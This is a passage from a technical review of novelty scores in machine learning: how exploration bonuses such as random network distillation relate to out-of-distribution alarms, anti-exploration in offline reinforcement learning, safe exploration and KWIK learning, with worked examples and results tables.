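| Sort blocks | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
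| Stack blocks | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Push a T-shaped object | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fold a rope | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Push a chair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On average, RND raised its correct alarms 18% of the way through a run, compared with 30% for the combination, but this gap overstates RND's advantage. With the T-shaped object, RND raised correct alarms after only 2% of the run, and its low accuracy suggests that it flagged most runs almost immediately, whether or not they later failed.

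The test measured how well RND detects failures, so these figures do not show that it is bad at detecting shift. The researchers had changed the shapes and positions of objects, and the policy could cope with some of the changes. An alarm on a successful run counted as an error even if the situation was unfamiliar. The combined alarm caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. When the researchers let either score set off the alarm, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

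The threshold may also have been too low. The formal limit on false alarms requires separate runs for training the RND network and for setting the threshold, but the experiments used the same runs for both. RND's error is usually smallest on the data it learned from, so new successful runs will tend to score higher than the calibration runs. Römer and colleagues report that reusing the runs worked well in practice.

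*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared RND with eight other scores, again without any examples of failure. Its version of RND scored observations together with the planned actions. In simulation, RND ranked in the top three in 10 of 16 accuracy comparisons and first in two. A new score based on a density model ranked in the top three in 11. On real robots, RND ranked in the top three in 8 of 12 comparisons but never first, while the density score ranked first in seven.

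The real robots had to fold a towel and wipe up a spill. In some tests, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or supplied a green towel when the robot had trained only with white and grey ones. Most detectors did worse in these tests when their thresholds were set on ordinary runs, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. The researchers got better results by setting new thresholds from successful runs under the changed conditions. Engineers can't do this for a change they didn't foresee, because they have no such runs to use.

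### Looking only a short way ahead

Müller and colleagues proposed in 2022 that researchers study how well exploration methods work as detectors after deployment. They named four candidates: the entropy of features that a random network extracts from states, RND's error, pseudo-counts, and the uncertainty of a network that predicts which action led from one state to the next.

A score based on the network's uncertainty could miss the locked gate. When the robot pushes against the gate, it stays where it is. A network that guesses the action from the robot's positions before and after would probably choose "lift", because lifting a parcel also leaves the robot in place. Its uncertainty could be low even though its guess is wrong. Comparing the guess with the real action would reveal the fault, but that is a different score from the proposed one.

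They also object that these methods "only explore the consequences of short-term decisions", without elaborating. This may mean that the scores describe the present situation and not where the policy is heading. For example, if a robot drives down a familiar aisle towards an open stairwell, its score will stay low until the robot reaches the stairwell. The objection also applies to most detectors built for deployment, since they score the latest step or a few recent ones.

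Exploration research already has a partial answer, because an exploring agent also needs to plan trips to distant unfamiliar places. In another chapter of the thesis, Zanger treats disagreement at each step as a reward and learns its expected future sum. Leaving out a constant, the rule is

$$b(s,a) = d(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[b(s',a')\right],$$

where $d$ is the disagreement about the present step, $b$ is the long-term score, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Just as a distant bonus raises the value of the places that lead to it, disagreement further along the route raises the present score. An alarm based on $b$ could therefore warn the robot well before it reached a place it had rarely visited.

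But the forecast comes from the training environment. If the stairwell was closed throughout training, nothing in the data indicates that the aisle now leads to a fall. A long-term score can help when a familiar route ends in an area the agent barely explored, but it cannot predict the consequences of a change the agent has not yet observed.

### Three signals in a video-streaming system

Rotman and colleagues drew on curiosity research for their measures of uncertainty, but their goal was "avoiding uncertainty at test time". Their video-streaming system uses a learned policy called Pensieve, which picks the quality of each segment of a few seconds, and falls back on a simple rule called Buffer-Based. They measured the viewer's experience as

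$$\text{QoE} = \sum_n R_n - \mu \sum_n T_n - \sum_n \lvert R_{n+1} - R_n\rvert,$$

where $R_n$ is the data rate of segment $n$, $T_n$ is the time the video stalls while that segment loads, and $\mu$ is the penalty for stalling. High quality adds to the total, while stalls and sudden changes in quality reduce it.

They tested three signals.

- **Input novelty.** A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of the training data. Its input is a series of averages and standard deviations of recent network speeds.
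- **Policy disagreement.** Five copies of Pensieve learn from the same data but start from different random weights. At each step, the program discards the two whose choices are furthest from the average and measures how much the other three differ.
- **Value disagreement.** Five networks estimate the future reward of a single copy of Pensieve. The program again discards two and measures how much the rest differ.

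The researchers set the thresholds so that all three systems performed equally well under the training conditions, since a cautious detector could otherwise look good elsewhere simply by switching often. Under the training conditions, all three did better than the simple rule but worse than Pensieve, so the protection lowered performance there.

The network speeds came from six datasets. One was recorded on 3G in Norway, one on 4G in Belgium, and the other four were generated from probability distributions. Training on each and testing on the other five gave 30 mismatched pairs. To make results comparable across pairs, scores were rescaled so that choosing the quality at random scored 0 and the simple rule scored 1. Pensieve alone usually scored below 1 and sometimes below 0.

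All three safeguards improved on Pensieve's worst, mean and median results. They compared with each other as follows.

| Signal | Worst pair | Mean | Median | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input novelty | Best of the three | Best of the three | Similar to value disagreement | Lower than value disagreement |
| Value disagreement | Lower than input novelty | Lower than input novelty | Similar to input novelty | Best of the three |
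| Policy disagreement | Much the lowest | Below random choice | Slightly the highest | Similar to input novelty |

Policy disagreement had the highest median but a mean below random choice, so it must have worked adequately on most pairs and failed very badly on a few.

Rotman and colleagues suggest that this happened because several policies can be good under the same conditions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from a familiar junction to the loading dock. Of five robots, two have learned to turn left, two to turn right and one to go straight. Whichever two the program discards, the remaining three will not all agree, even though none of them lacks data. The threshold must be high enough to tolerate this disagreement if the system is to match the others under familiar conditions, but the system may then miss a real shift. Value disagreement avoids this problem because all five networks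 estimate the reward of the same policy, so there is only one right answer.

Input novelty had the best worst-case results because the system switched from Pensieve to the simple rule whenever network conditions were unfamiliar, even if Pensieve might have performed well. When value disagreement stayed low in unfamiliar conditions, the system kept using Pensieve, which sometimes gave viewers better quality than the simple rule and sometimes worse.

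The researchers describe their account of policy disagreement as a conjecture, and the way the system used the signal may also have contributed to the result. The system switched when the *variance* of the disagreement over the last five steps stayed above a threshold. Strong but constant disagreement has zero variance, so it would not trigger a switch. The system applied the same rule to value disagreement, so the rule alone can't explain why the two signals performed differently.

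Input novelty also had an easier task than it would have on a robot with a camera, because a few averages and standard deviations describe a network's speed well. The researchers gave it a longer window on the generated data after seeing that it needed one to perform well. Training it took less than eight seconds, compared with about four hours for a value network and eight hours for a copy of Pensieve. None of the three signals was a bonus reused from exploration, so the experiment adds evidence about the methods but doesn't test frozen exploration scores.

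### Which scores should transfer

The theory and experiments suggest different answers for different scores. The table considers the unfamiliar annex and the locked gate.

| Exploration score | Annex | Locked gate | Main difficulty after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts or pseudo-counts of states | Should detect it | Should miss it | The counts may include places the policy has forgotten |
| RND on observations | Should detect it if it looks different | Should miss it | As for counts, and equal experience can give unequal scores |
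| Disagreement between transition models | Should detect it if the models extrapolate differently | Should miss it | The models can agree on an outdated prediction |
| Error of a transition model | May miss it | Should detect it | Random but familiar events also score high |
| Improvement in prediction | Should miss it | Should miss it | A frozen model does not improve |
| Disagreement between policies | Unreliable | Unreliable | Several policies can be equally good |

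Prediction error makes a poor exploration bonus when the world contains a noisy TV, but it is the best suited of these scores to detecting the locked gate because it compares a prediction with what happened. Engineers would still need to allow for ordinary randomness, as PEDM does by predicting a range of outcomes.

The choice of features also matters at test time. Pathak and colleagues' action-based features help an exploring agent ignore leaves in the wind, and they would keep a detector from raising false alarms about the same leaves. But the detector might also miss smoke at the end of an aisle until the smoke affected the robot's movements.

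Hou and colleagues' bonus measures improvement in prediction, which stops once the model is frozen. Engineers could run a trial update on each new input and then undo it, as they would have to for pseudo-counts. But if a broken camera produced pure static, the model would have nothing to learn from it, so the score would stay low despite the obvious fault.

RND is the most promising candidate for detecting unfamiliar observations if engineers freeze its input scaling along with its weights. If the running mean and standard deviation kept adapting, a steady sensor fault could gradually look normal. The standard scaling also clips inputs at five standard deviations, so the network receives the same value whether a reading is slightly or far beyond that limit. A simple range check on each sensor would catch such readings.

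### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would train the simulated warehouse robot with an exploration bonus while the annex stays closed, and then compare three versions of the same score:

- the score exactly as exploration left it;
- the same method, retrained from scratch on a random sample of everything the robot met during training;
- the same method, retrained on runs of the finished policy.

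If the score retrained on the random sample beats the leftover one, the order in which the data arrived made the leftover score worse, for example because the network forgot early experience. If the score trained on the finished policy's runs does better still, the exploring robot's data were the wrong reference.

The researchers would then open the annex, lock the gate, smudge the lens and, as a harmless change, replace the lamps with ones of another colour. They would set each threshold on separate ordinary runs so that all versions had the same false-alarm rate, and pair every changed run with a matching unchanged run, as Mittag and colleagues do. The robot should continue after each alarm so that the researchers can also see which alarms preceded a failure. PEDM, a detector designed for deployment, could serve as a comparison.

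Researchers would need to repeat this with several training runs and many kinds of bonus. With ten or more kinds of bonus, they could also check whether the scores that help most with exploration tend to be the best detectors, which a comparison of two methods cannot show.

A score left over from exploration would have to work almost as well as a retrained one to be worth keeping, because retraining can take little data. Römer and colleagues needed only ten successful runs on a real robot. Reusing the old score would help most where even a few extra runs are hard to collect, or where the engineers no longer have access to the training environment.

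## Cases that fit neither use neatly

A robot exploring with a novelty bonus is still learning and seeks unfamiliar places, while a deployed robot with a test-time alarm has finished learning and avoids them. These two differences don't always occur together. Some systems avoid the unfamiliar while still learning, and others seek it after they have finished learning.

| | Seeks the unfamiliar | Avoids the unfamiliar |
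|---|---|---|
| Still learning | Exploration bonus | Learning from a fixed dataset, with a penalty for novelty |
| No longer learning | Experiments to find out whether the environment has changed | Alarm, followed by a stop or a switch to a safer controller |

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Suppose the warehouse company has a year of recordings of robots that an older program controlled. It wants to train a better policy from these recordings without running an untrained robot in the warehouse. Training a policy only from recorded data is called offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) names health care and autonomous driving as fields where an agent may be unable to collect its own data.

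Such an agent may overestimate an action that is missing from the data and never discover the error. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract an exploration bonus $b$ from the reward instead of adding it, an approach they call anti-exploration.

Changing the sign is not enough, because the bonus also has to move. For a recorded step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, a Q-learning agent adjusts its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards a target. The obvious way to penalise novelty is

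$$r - b(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

But $s$ and $a$ come from the dataset, so $b(s,a)$ is close to zero and the penalty does almost nothing. The untested action is $a'$, which the agent picks from everything it could do next. The penalty therefore belongs there:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \left[Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\right].$$

Suppose a recorded step takes the robot to a junction, with $r = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The recordings contain many left turns at this junction but no right turns. The agent correctly values turning left at 5 and wrongly values turning right at 9. The bonus is 0.1 for turning left and 6 for turning right. Without a penalty, the target is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The first formula subtracts the recorded step's bonus of 0.1, which gives 8.0. The second subtracts each turn's bonus from its value, which leaves 4.9 for left and 3 for right. The target is then 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.41,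 close to the correct 4.5.

Rezaeifar and colleagues show that the two formulas lead to the same policy if the agent can compute exact values for every state and action. The first formula would then penalise the right turn when the agent updated its value for turning right. An offline agent never makes that update, because no recording contains a right turn.

An offline reinforcement learning agent can improve its policy for weeks without collecting new data, so its reference data stay fixed, as they do for an out-of-distribution detector at test time. Whether reference data should grow therefore depends on whether the agent collects new data, not on whether it is still learning. Without new data, the agent also can't discover that it has penalised a good but rarely recorded action too heavily.

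### Why random network distillation seemed too weak

RND, which scores an input by one network's error in copying another, was a natural choice for the penalty. Rezaeifar and colleagues tested it on recordings of a simulated walking robot. They compared the scores of recorded actions with those of random actions, recorded actions with added noise, and actions swapped between states. RND gave all four kinds of action similar scores. An autoencoder, which compresses each action and then tries to reconstruct it, separated the recorded actions from the others more clearly, so they used that instead.

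In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the main part of this test and got the opposite result. RND separated recorded from altered actions about as well as disagreement among 25 value networks did. Nikulin and colleagues found that the copying network in the earlier team's published code had two fewer layers than its target, so it may have been unable to copy the target even on familiar data. They could not confirm that the earlier team's published result used those settings.

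Yet agents trained with the RND penalty still performed poorly. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value estimates and trained the policy only to choose actions with a low penalty, while keeping some variety. Recorded actions had the lowest penalty, so the policy should have learned to imitate them, but it didn't, and its actions kept a much higher penalty than the recorded ones.

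The likely reason is how the score changes between familiar and unfamiliar actions. A policy network improves in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the penalty. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, following that direction led to the recorded actions only from nearby starting points. Farther away, the directions were erratic.

The remedy was to change how RND's target network combines the state with the action. The simple version joins the two lists of numbers and feeds them in together. Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, instead uses the state to rescale and shift the features $h$ that the network computes from the action,

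$$h_{\text{new}} = g(s) \odot h + c(s),$$

where $g$ and $c$ are learned or random functions of the state and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. In the toy problem, the directions now led smoothly to the recorded actions from everywhere. In the walking tasks, the policy learned to imitate the recordings. Nikulin and colleagues caution that the toy problem does not prove that the same thing happens in larger ones.

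A novelty score can have a perfect AUROC and still be a bad penalty. An alarm only requires the score to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. An exploring agent like Burda and colleagues' receives its bonus as a number after it acts, so it doesn't use the score's gradient. But if a policy learns by following that gradient, the gradient has to point in the right direction, even among actions that are all clearly unfamiliar.

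### One bonus with either sign

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) presents DRND, a forerunner of RDD (described earlier) that uses one bonus for both purposes. Each time the copying network sees an input, the program randomly picks one of several fixed networks to supply the target. As in RDD, the best prediction for an input after $n$ visits is the average of its $n$ randomly drawn targets.

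If the targets' outputs for an input have mean $\mu$ and mean square $B_2$, their variance is $B_2 - \mu^2$. The average $f$ of $n$ draws then has an expected square of $\mu^2 + (B_2-\mu^2)/n$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f^2 - \mu^2}{B_2 - \mu^2}\right] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The square root of this fraction estimates $1/\sqrt n$, the classic bonus for visit counts. The estimate is poor for rare inputs. Suppose there are two targets, with outputs 1 and 3, so that $\mu = 2$ and $B_2 = 5$. After one visit, $f$ is 1 or 3 and the fraction is −3 or 5. These average to the correct value, 1, but each is far from it, and −3 has no real square root. Yang, Tao and colleagues add a second term, the squared distance between $f$ and $\mu$, which is more reliable after few visits.

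For exploration, DRND adds the bonus for the current state to the reward. For learning from recordings, it subtracts the bonus for the next state and action from the next value, as in the corrected formula above. Both uses compute the bonus the same way, but each trains its own networks on its own data. In exploration, DRND scored higher than RND on all three Atari games in the comparison, including *Montezuma's Revenge*.

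The offline tests use D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The locomotion tasks involve running or hopping, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze.

| Penalty | Locomotion, 18 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RND with FiLM, as Nikulin and colleagues report it | 85.2 | 76.6 |
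| The same method, as Tarasov and colleagues report it | 82.6 | 60.9 |
| DRND | 86.0 | 76.0 |
| RFF-RND | 87.8 | 76.6 |

DRND's gain in AntMaze looks large against the second row, which Yang, Tao and colleagues used for comparison, but disappears against the first. Nikulin and colleagues averaged only four training runs per dataset, and their score on one maze had a standard deviation of 35.7 points, so their average may be high by chance. Methods without a novelty score can also do well. CQL, which directly lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions, scored 73.6 on locomotion and 50.6 in AntMaze, while the newer ReBRAC reached about 77 in AntMaze.

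The last row comes from *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which trained RND on points on a ring. RND also gave low scores to the empty middle, because the copying network matched the target's outputs there without being trained on them. An RND alarm would miss such points, and an RND bonus would give an explorer no reason to visit them.

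Their remedy replaces the target network with random waves, $\sqrt2\cos(\omega^\top x + c)$. Short waves are hard to extrapolate beyond the data, so the copying network makes large errors in the gap, as it should. But if the waves are too short, small random changes in a sensor reading also look new, which brings back the noisy-TV problem. A simple rule for choosing the wavelength did about as well as the best setting on only 10 of 17 datasets.

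RFF-RND also generally improved exploration in Atari games and robot tasks. With both RFF-RND and DRND, changing the score helped agents seek unfamiliar states when exploring and avoid them when needed. This is some evidence that the two uses need a similar estimate of unfamiliarity, although the researchers mostly judged the estimate by the agents' rewards.

A novelty score may also be used only to measure how far a learning agent has moved from its old data. *ANCHOR* (2026) studies agents that learn from recordings first and then continue learning in the environment. It fits RND to the recordings, freezes it, and sets a threshold that 5% of recorded states exceed. In a door-opening task, about 95% of the states the agent reached while learning in the environment exceeded that threshold. The agent got no reward or penalty for reaching them.

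### Exploration where harm is permanent

Offline learning avoids dangerous trials because the agent runs no trials of its own. Safe exploration is harder because the agent has to collect its own data in a place where one mistake may be irreversible. For example, a fall down the open stairwell in the annex would end the robot's training.

Suppose a visit to a new place is worth 1 to the robot and a fall costs 500. The visit is worthwhile only if the chance $p$ of a fall satisfies

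$$(1-p)\times 1 > p \times 500,$$

that is, if it is below 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. The robot would need about 1,500 visits to similar places without a fall to be 95% sure that the chance is that low. It can't learn this safely by trial, so the engineers have to supply some knowledge from outside, such as a floor plan, a simulator or a sensor that detects the edge of a floor.

A novelty score cannot replace this knowledge, because it gives the same value to a harmless new room and a new room with a hole in the floor. But it does identify where the robot's predictions of danger are least reliable. An engineer could therefore use the score both to attract the robot to the annex and to make it drive slowly there, look before it moves, and stay where it has a known route back.

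Safe exploration belongs in more than one cell of the table because the robot seeks unfamiliar information while avoiding unfamiliar risk. It is better to describe individual decisions, rather than whole systems, as seeking or avoiding the unfamiliar.

### Avoiding the unfamiliar before acting

A deployed system can also avoid unfamiliar situations without raising an alarm. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) studies a simulated robot arm that plans its movements with a world model, a network that predicts what the scene will look like after each action. The planner tries many action sequences in the model and keeps those predicted to end closest to the goal. Where the model had little training data, a bad plan may look good because the prediction is wrong.

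They train an autoencoder on the same images as the world model. Its reconstruction error for a predicted scene $z_i$ is the novelty score $L_r(z_i)$, and the planner minimises

$$L = L_g + w\sum_i L_r(z_i),$$

where $L_g$ is the predicted distance from the goal and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose one plan ends at a distance of 1 with a total novelty of 8, and another ends at a distance of 2 with a total novelty of 2. With $w = 0.25$ their costs are 3 and 2.5, so the planner takes the second, more familiar plan. With $w = 0.125$ they are 2 and 2.25, and it takes the first.

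The penalty reduced the final distance from the goal from 0.391 to 0.362 for pushing small particles, from 1.394 to 1.014 for a rope, and from 9.228 to 5.372 for a cloth. These gains probably overstate the benefit, because each is averaged over only five scenes and uses the best of four penalty weights for that task. With a weight of 0.125, the particles ended up farther from the goal than without a penalty.

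This method belongs with out-of-distribution detection at test time because both networks have finished training by the time the planner uses them. Its formula resembles anti-exploration, in which a system avoids novelty while it learns. Unlike the usual test-time detector, it has no threshold, and the system uses the score to choose its next action.

A common way to improve a language model's answers is to generate many candidates and pick the one that a second network, the reward model, rates highest. As the number of candidates grows, the top-rated one is more likely to be a strange answer that the reward model overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) subtracts a novelty score from each candidate's rating. With 512 candidates for each school mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 81.1%.

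The novelty score comes from a network that learns to copy the reward model's internal features on typical answers. With RND's random target instead, accuracy in a similar test reached 74.9% at the best setting, compared with 81.0% when the target was the reward model's features. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, choosing the least novel answer and ignoring the reward model's score worked best, with 22.1% correct, compared with 11.0% when the two scores were combined. The reward model mostly hurt accuracy on these problems, and it scored 1.7% by itself.

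During training, novelty can be rewarded instead. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) adds an RND bonus to the reward to make language models try more varied solutions. Like Yu and colleagues' score, this bonus is a network's error in predicting a fixed target from a language model's internal features.

### Experiments on a changed world

The remaining cell is for systems that have finished learning their task and seek unfamiliar evidence. They are useful because a passive detector can find only the changes that the system encounters while following its policy. If the warehouse robot's usual route doesn't pass the locked gate, even an excellent transition model will never flag the gate.

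An agent's ordinary behaviour may also leave the cause of a problem unclear. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota et al., 2021) gives the example of an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in various crosswinds. If an engine fails, the agent may mistake the aircraft's odd movements for the effects of a strong wind and increase the fuel flow, which could be disastrous. A human pilot might turn the aircraft gently from side to side to see how it responds.

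Their agent does something similar. It trained in many versions of an environment in which some properties, such as the weight of a block, varied and others, such as the condition of the agent's motors, did not. A new weight at test time counts as familiar, while a broken motor counts as out of distribution. Suppose the agent now fails to lift a block.

1. It finds the training environments that most resemble the present one, which are those with heavy blocks.
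2. It searches for a sequence of actions whose results divide these environments and the present one into two compact groups, as far apart as possible.
3. If the present environment ends up in a group of its own, the agent concludes that something has changed that never varied in training.

The search maximises the smallest distance between the groups minus the largest distance within each. Suppose three heavy blocks rise by 2, 3 and 4 cm in training, and the present block rises by 3 cm. No division of these results scores above 0, so lifting is a bad test. If the agent waves its empty arm instead, the arm moves 40, 41 and 42 cm in the training environments but only 20 cm now. The division into {40, 41, 42} and {20} scores 20 − 2 − 0 = 18 and isolates the present environment, so the motor is at fault regardless of the block's weight.

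In simulations, Sontakke and colleagues found that the agents invented sensible experiments. Some let themselves fall to measure gravity, and others used their bodies as sails to detect wind. With a robot hand trained on blocks of different weights, the method detected every change in sensor frequency without a false alarm. It did much worse when a property stayed close to its training value, and often missed 20% changes in the mass of two simulated robots.

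Unlike a passive alarm, the method needs access to the training environments for comparison and has to optimise its experiments at test time. The agent is therefore still learning, even though its task policy is fixed. The experiments may also be dangerous. For example, turning an aircraft from side to side is a reasonable test at high altitude but perhaps too dangerous just above the runway.

This kind of seeking also has a different aim from an exploration bonus. The agent looks for actions that would give different results depending on which explanation is true, rather than for places with little data, and it may find those actions somewhere entirely familiar.

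### Collecting flagged inputs

The people who maintain a deployed system sometimes use its novelty detector to find new training data. Suppose the company that makes the food app saves all the photographs the detector flags, pays people to label them, and retrains the network each month. The app still can't choose which photograph it receives next, but the company uses the novelty score to choose which photographs to train the network on.

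This changes what counts as a good detector. In the earlier example, only 950 of the app's 50,900 alarms were correct. The same detector is valuable as a filter for labelling, because workers can dismiss a false alarm at a glance and would have to check about 950,000 photographs at random to find as many new ones.

The monthly retraining will not include the 50 new photographs that the detector missed. These may be the ones that most resemble the network's training data, and that it therefore labels wrongly with confidence. The company would also need to label some unflagged photographs to check this.

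### When training never ends

In the monthly cycle, it is always clear whether the network is learning. This can be less clear in continual learning, where a system learns one task after another and keeps what it learned before. In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) want such systems to go on learning after deployment without engineers. Their example is a robot that greets hotel guests by name. When it sees someone new, it asks for the person's name, takes some pictures and learns to recognise the face, so the guest no longer counts as new the next time they meet.

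The robot detects a new guest at test time and uses the detection to obtain training data, so Liu and colleagues treat novelty detection and OOD detection as the same task. The falling novelty score is correct here because the detector and the classifier learn together. That condition was not met when someone left the visit counter running on a robot with a frozen policy.

A neural network may no longer recognize something it has seen before, because learning a new task can make it lose part of an old one. This is known as catastrophic forgetting. If learning David's face makes a robot forget John's, John should become novel again, but a list of everyone the robot has met would still class him as familiar.

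Detection is also part of the learning problem itself. Suppose the robot learns John and Ana on Monday and David and Mei on Tuesday. To recognise David, it has to combine two judgements,

$$P(\text{David}) = P(\text{Tuesday's group}) \times P(\text{David} \mid \text{Tuesday's group}).$$

A model trained on Monday to distinguish John from Ana may confidently label David as "John" unless it can also detect that he is neither. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that good OOD detection is necessary to do this kind of learning well.

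A high novelty score doesn't determine how the robot should respond, because the robot may be looking at a guest with luggage, a courier or a dog. Liu and colleagues therefore add a step between detection and response, in which the robot identifies what kind of new thing it has found. It then asks a guest for a name, ignores a courier, and tells the staff about a dog. So the robot seeks some unfamiliar things and leaves others alone, using the same measure of novelty for both.

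### Learners that know what they know

In all these cases, the designers have to hope that a high novelty score coincides with ignorance. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learning, called KWIK, that guarantees this connection. For each input, the learner must either predict the answer or reply "I don't know". It must also satisfy two conditions.

- With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prediction it makes in the whole run is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.
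- The number of times it replies "I don't know" has a fixed limit, $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$.

The learner receives the correct answer only after it reports that it doesn't know. The inputs may come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, so the guarantee doesn't depend on their distribution. This matters for an agent whose decisions affect its later inputs.

The main example is an agent that repeatedly travels from one point to another by one of three routes. Each stretch of road has a known list of three numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The agent doesn't know the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0.

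| Route | Stretches | True cost | Cost if all weights are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four [1,1,1], two [0,0,1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | four [1,1,1], one [1,0,0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | four [1,1,1], one [0,1,1], one [0,0,0] | 14 | 14 |

The agent tries the middle route first because it has the fewest stretches. It learns that [1,1,1] costs 3 and [1,0,0] costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these observations perfectly, so an agent that only fits the data may settle on them. If it does, it will keep taking the middle route and never discover that the top one is cheaper.

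A KWIK learner instead predicts only the costs that follow from its observations. Since [0,1,1] is [1,1,1] minus [1,0,0], its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2, so the bottom route costs 14. But no combination of the observed stretches gives [0,0,1], so the learner outputs "I don't know". The agent provisionally assumes that this stretch is free, tries the top route and finds that the stretch is free. This determines all three weights, so the agent can take the cheapest route with confidence.

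The reply "I don't know" therefore serves both purposes, because the agent collects data when it gets that reply and can rely on the prediction when it gets any other. Li, Littman and Walsh developed the idea from exploration methods such as Rmax, which encourage an agent to visit states it doesn't know well. They suggest that it could also help with anomaly detection.

KWIK also distinguishes inputs the learner has not seen from inputs whose answers it cannot predict. The agent had never seen the stretch [0,1,1], so a visit counter would give it the highest possible novelty score. The KWIK learner could compute the stretch's cost exactly from those it had seen, so it would raise no alarm. Engineers want the warehouse robot to behave the same way in an annex that works like the main aisle.

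The guarantee can be expensive. To know the chance that a parcel will slip to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the standard KWIK method for a biased coin needs

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} = \frac{1}{2(0.05)^2}\ln\frac{2}{0.05} \approx 738$$

trials. Some problems are far worse. Suppose an outcome occurs only when a certain subset of $n$ yes-or-no conditions holds. A learner that may guess can find the subset after at most $n+1$ mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to admit ignorance a number of times that grows like $2^{n/2}$, which for 40 conditions is about a million.

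It also assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers. If the cost of a road were not a weighted sum, the agent could derive a wrong cost for [0,1,1] and be certain of it. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes this assumption.

Finally, KWIK allows the inputs to change in any way, but the relationship between inputs and answers must stay the same. If someone locked the warehouse gate after the learner had classed it as known, the learner would keep predicting that "drive on" leads to the packing area. It would never find out that this was wrong, because under the protocol it receives answers only when it outputs "I don't know". A real robot sees the result of every action, so it could compare each result with its prediction, as PEDM does, and stop classing the gate as known when the two differ.
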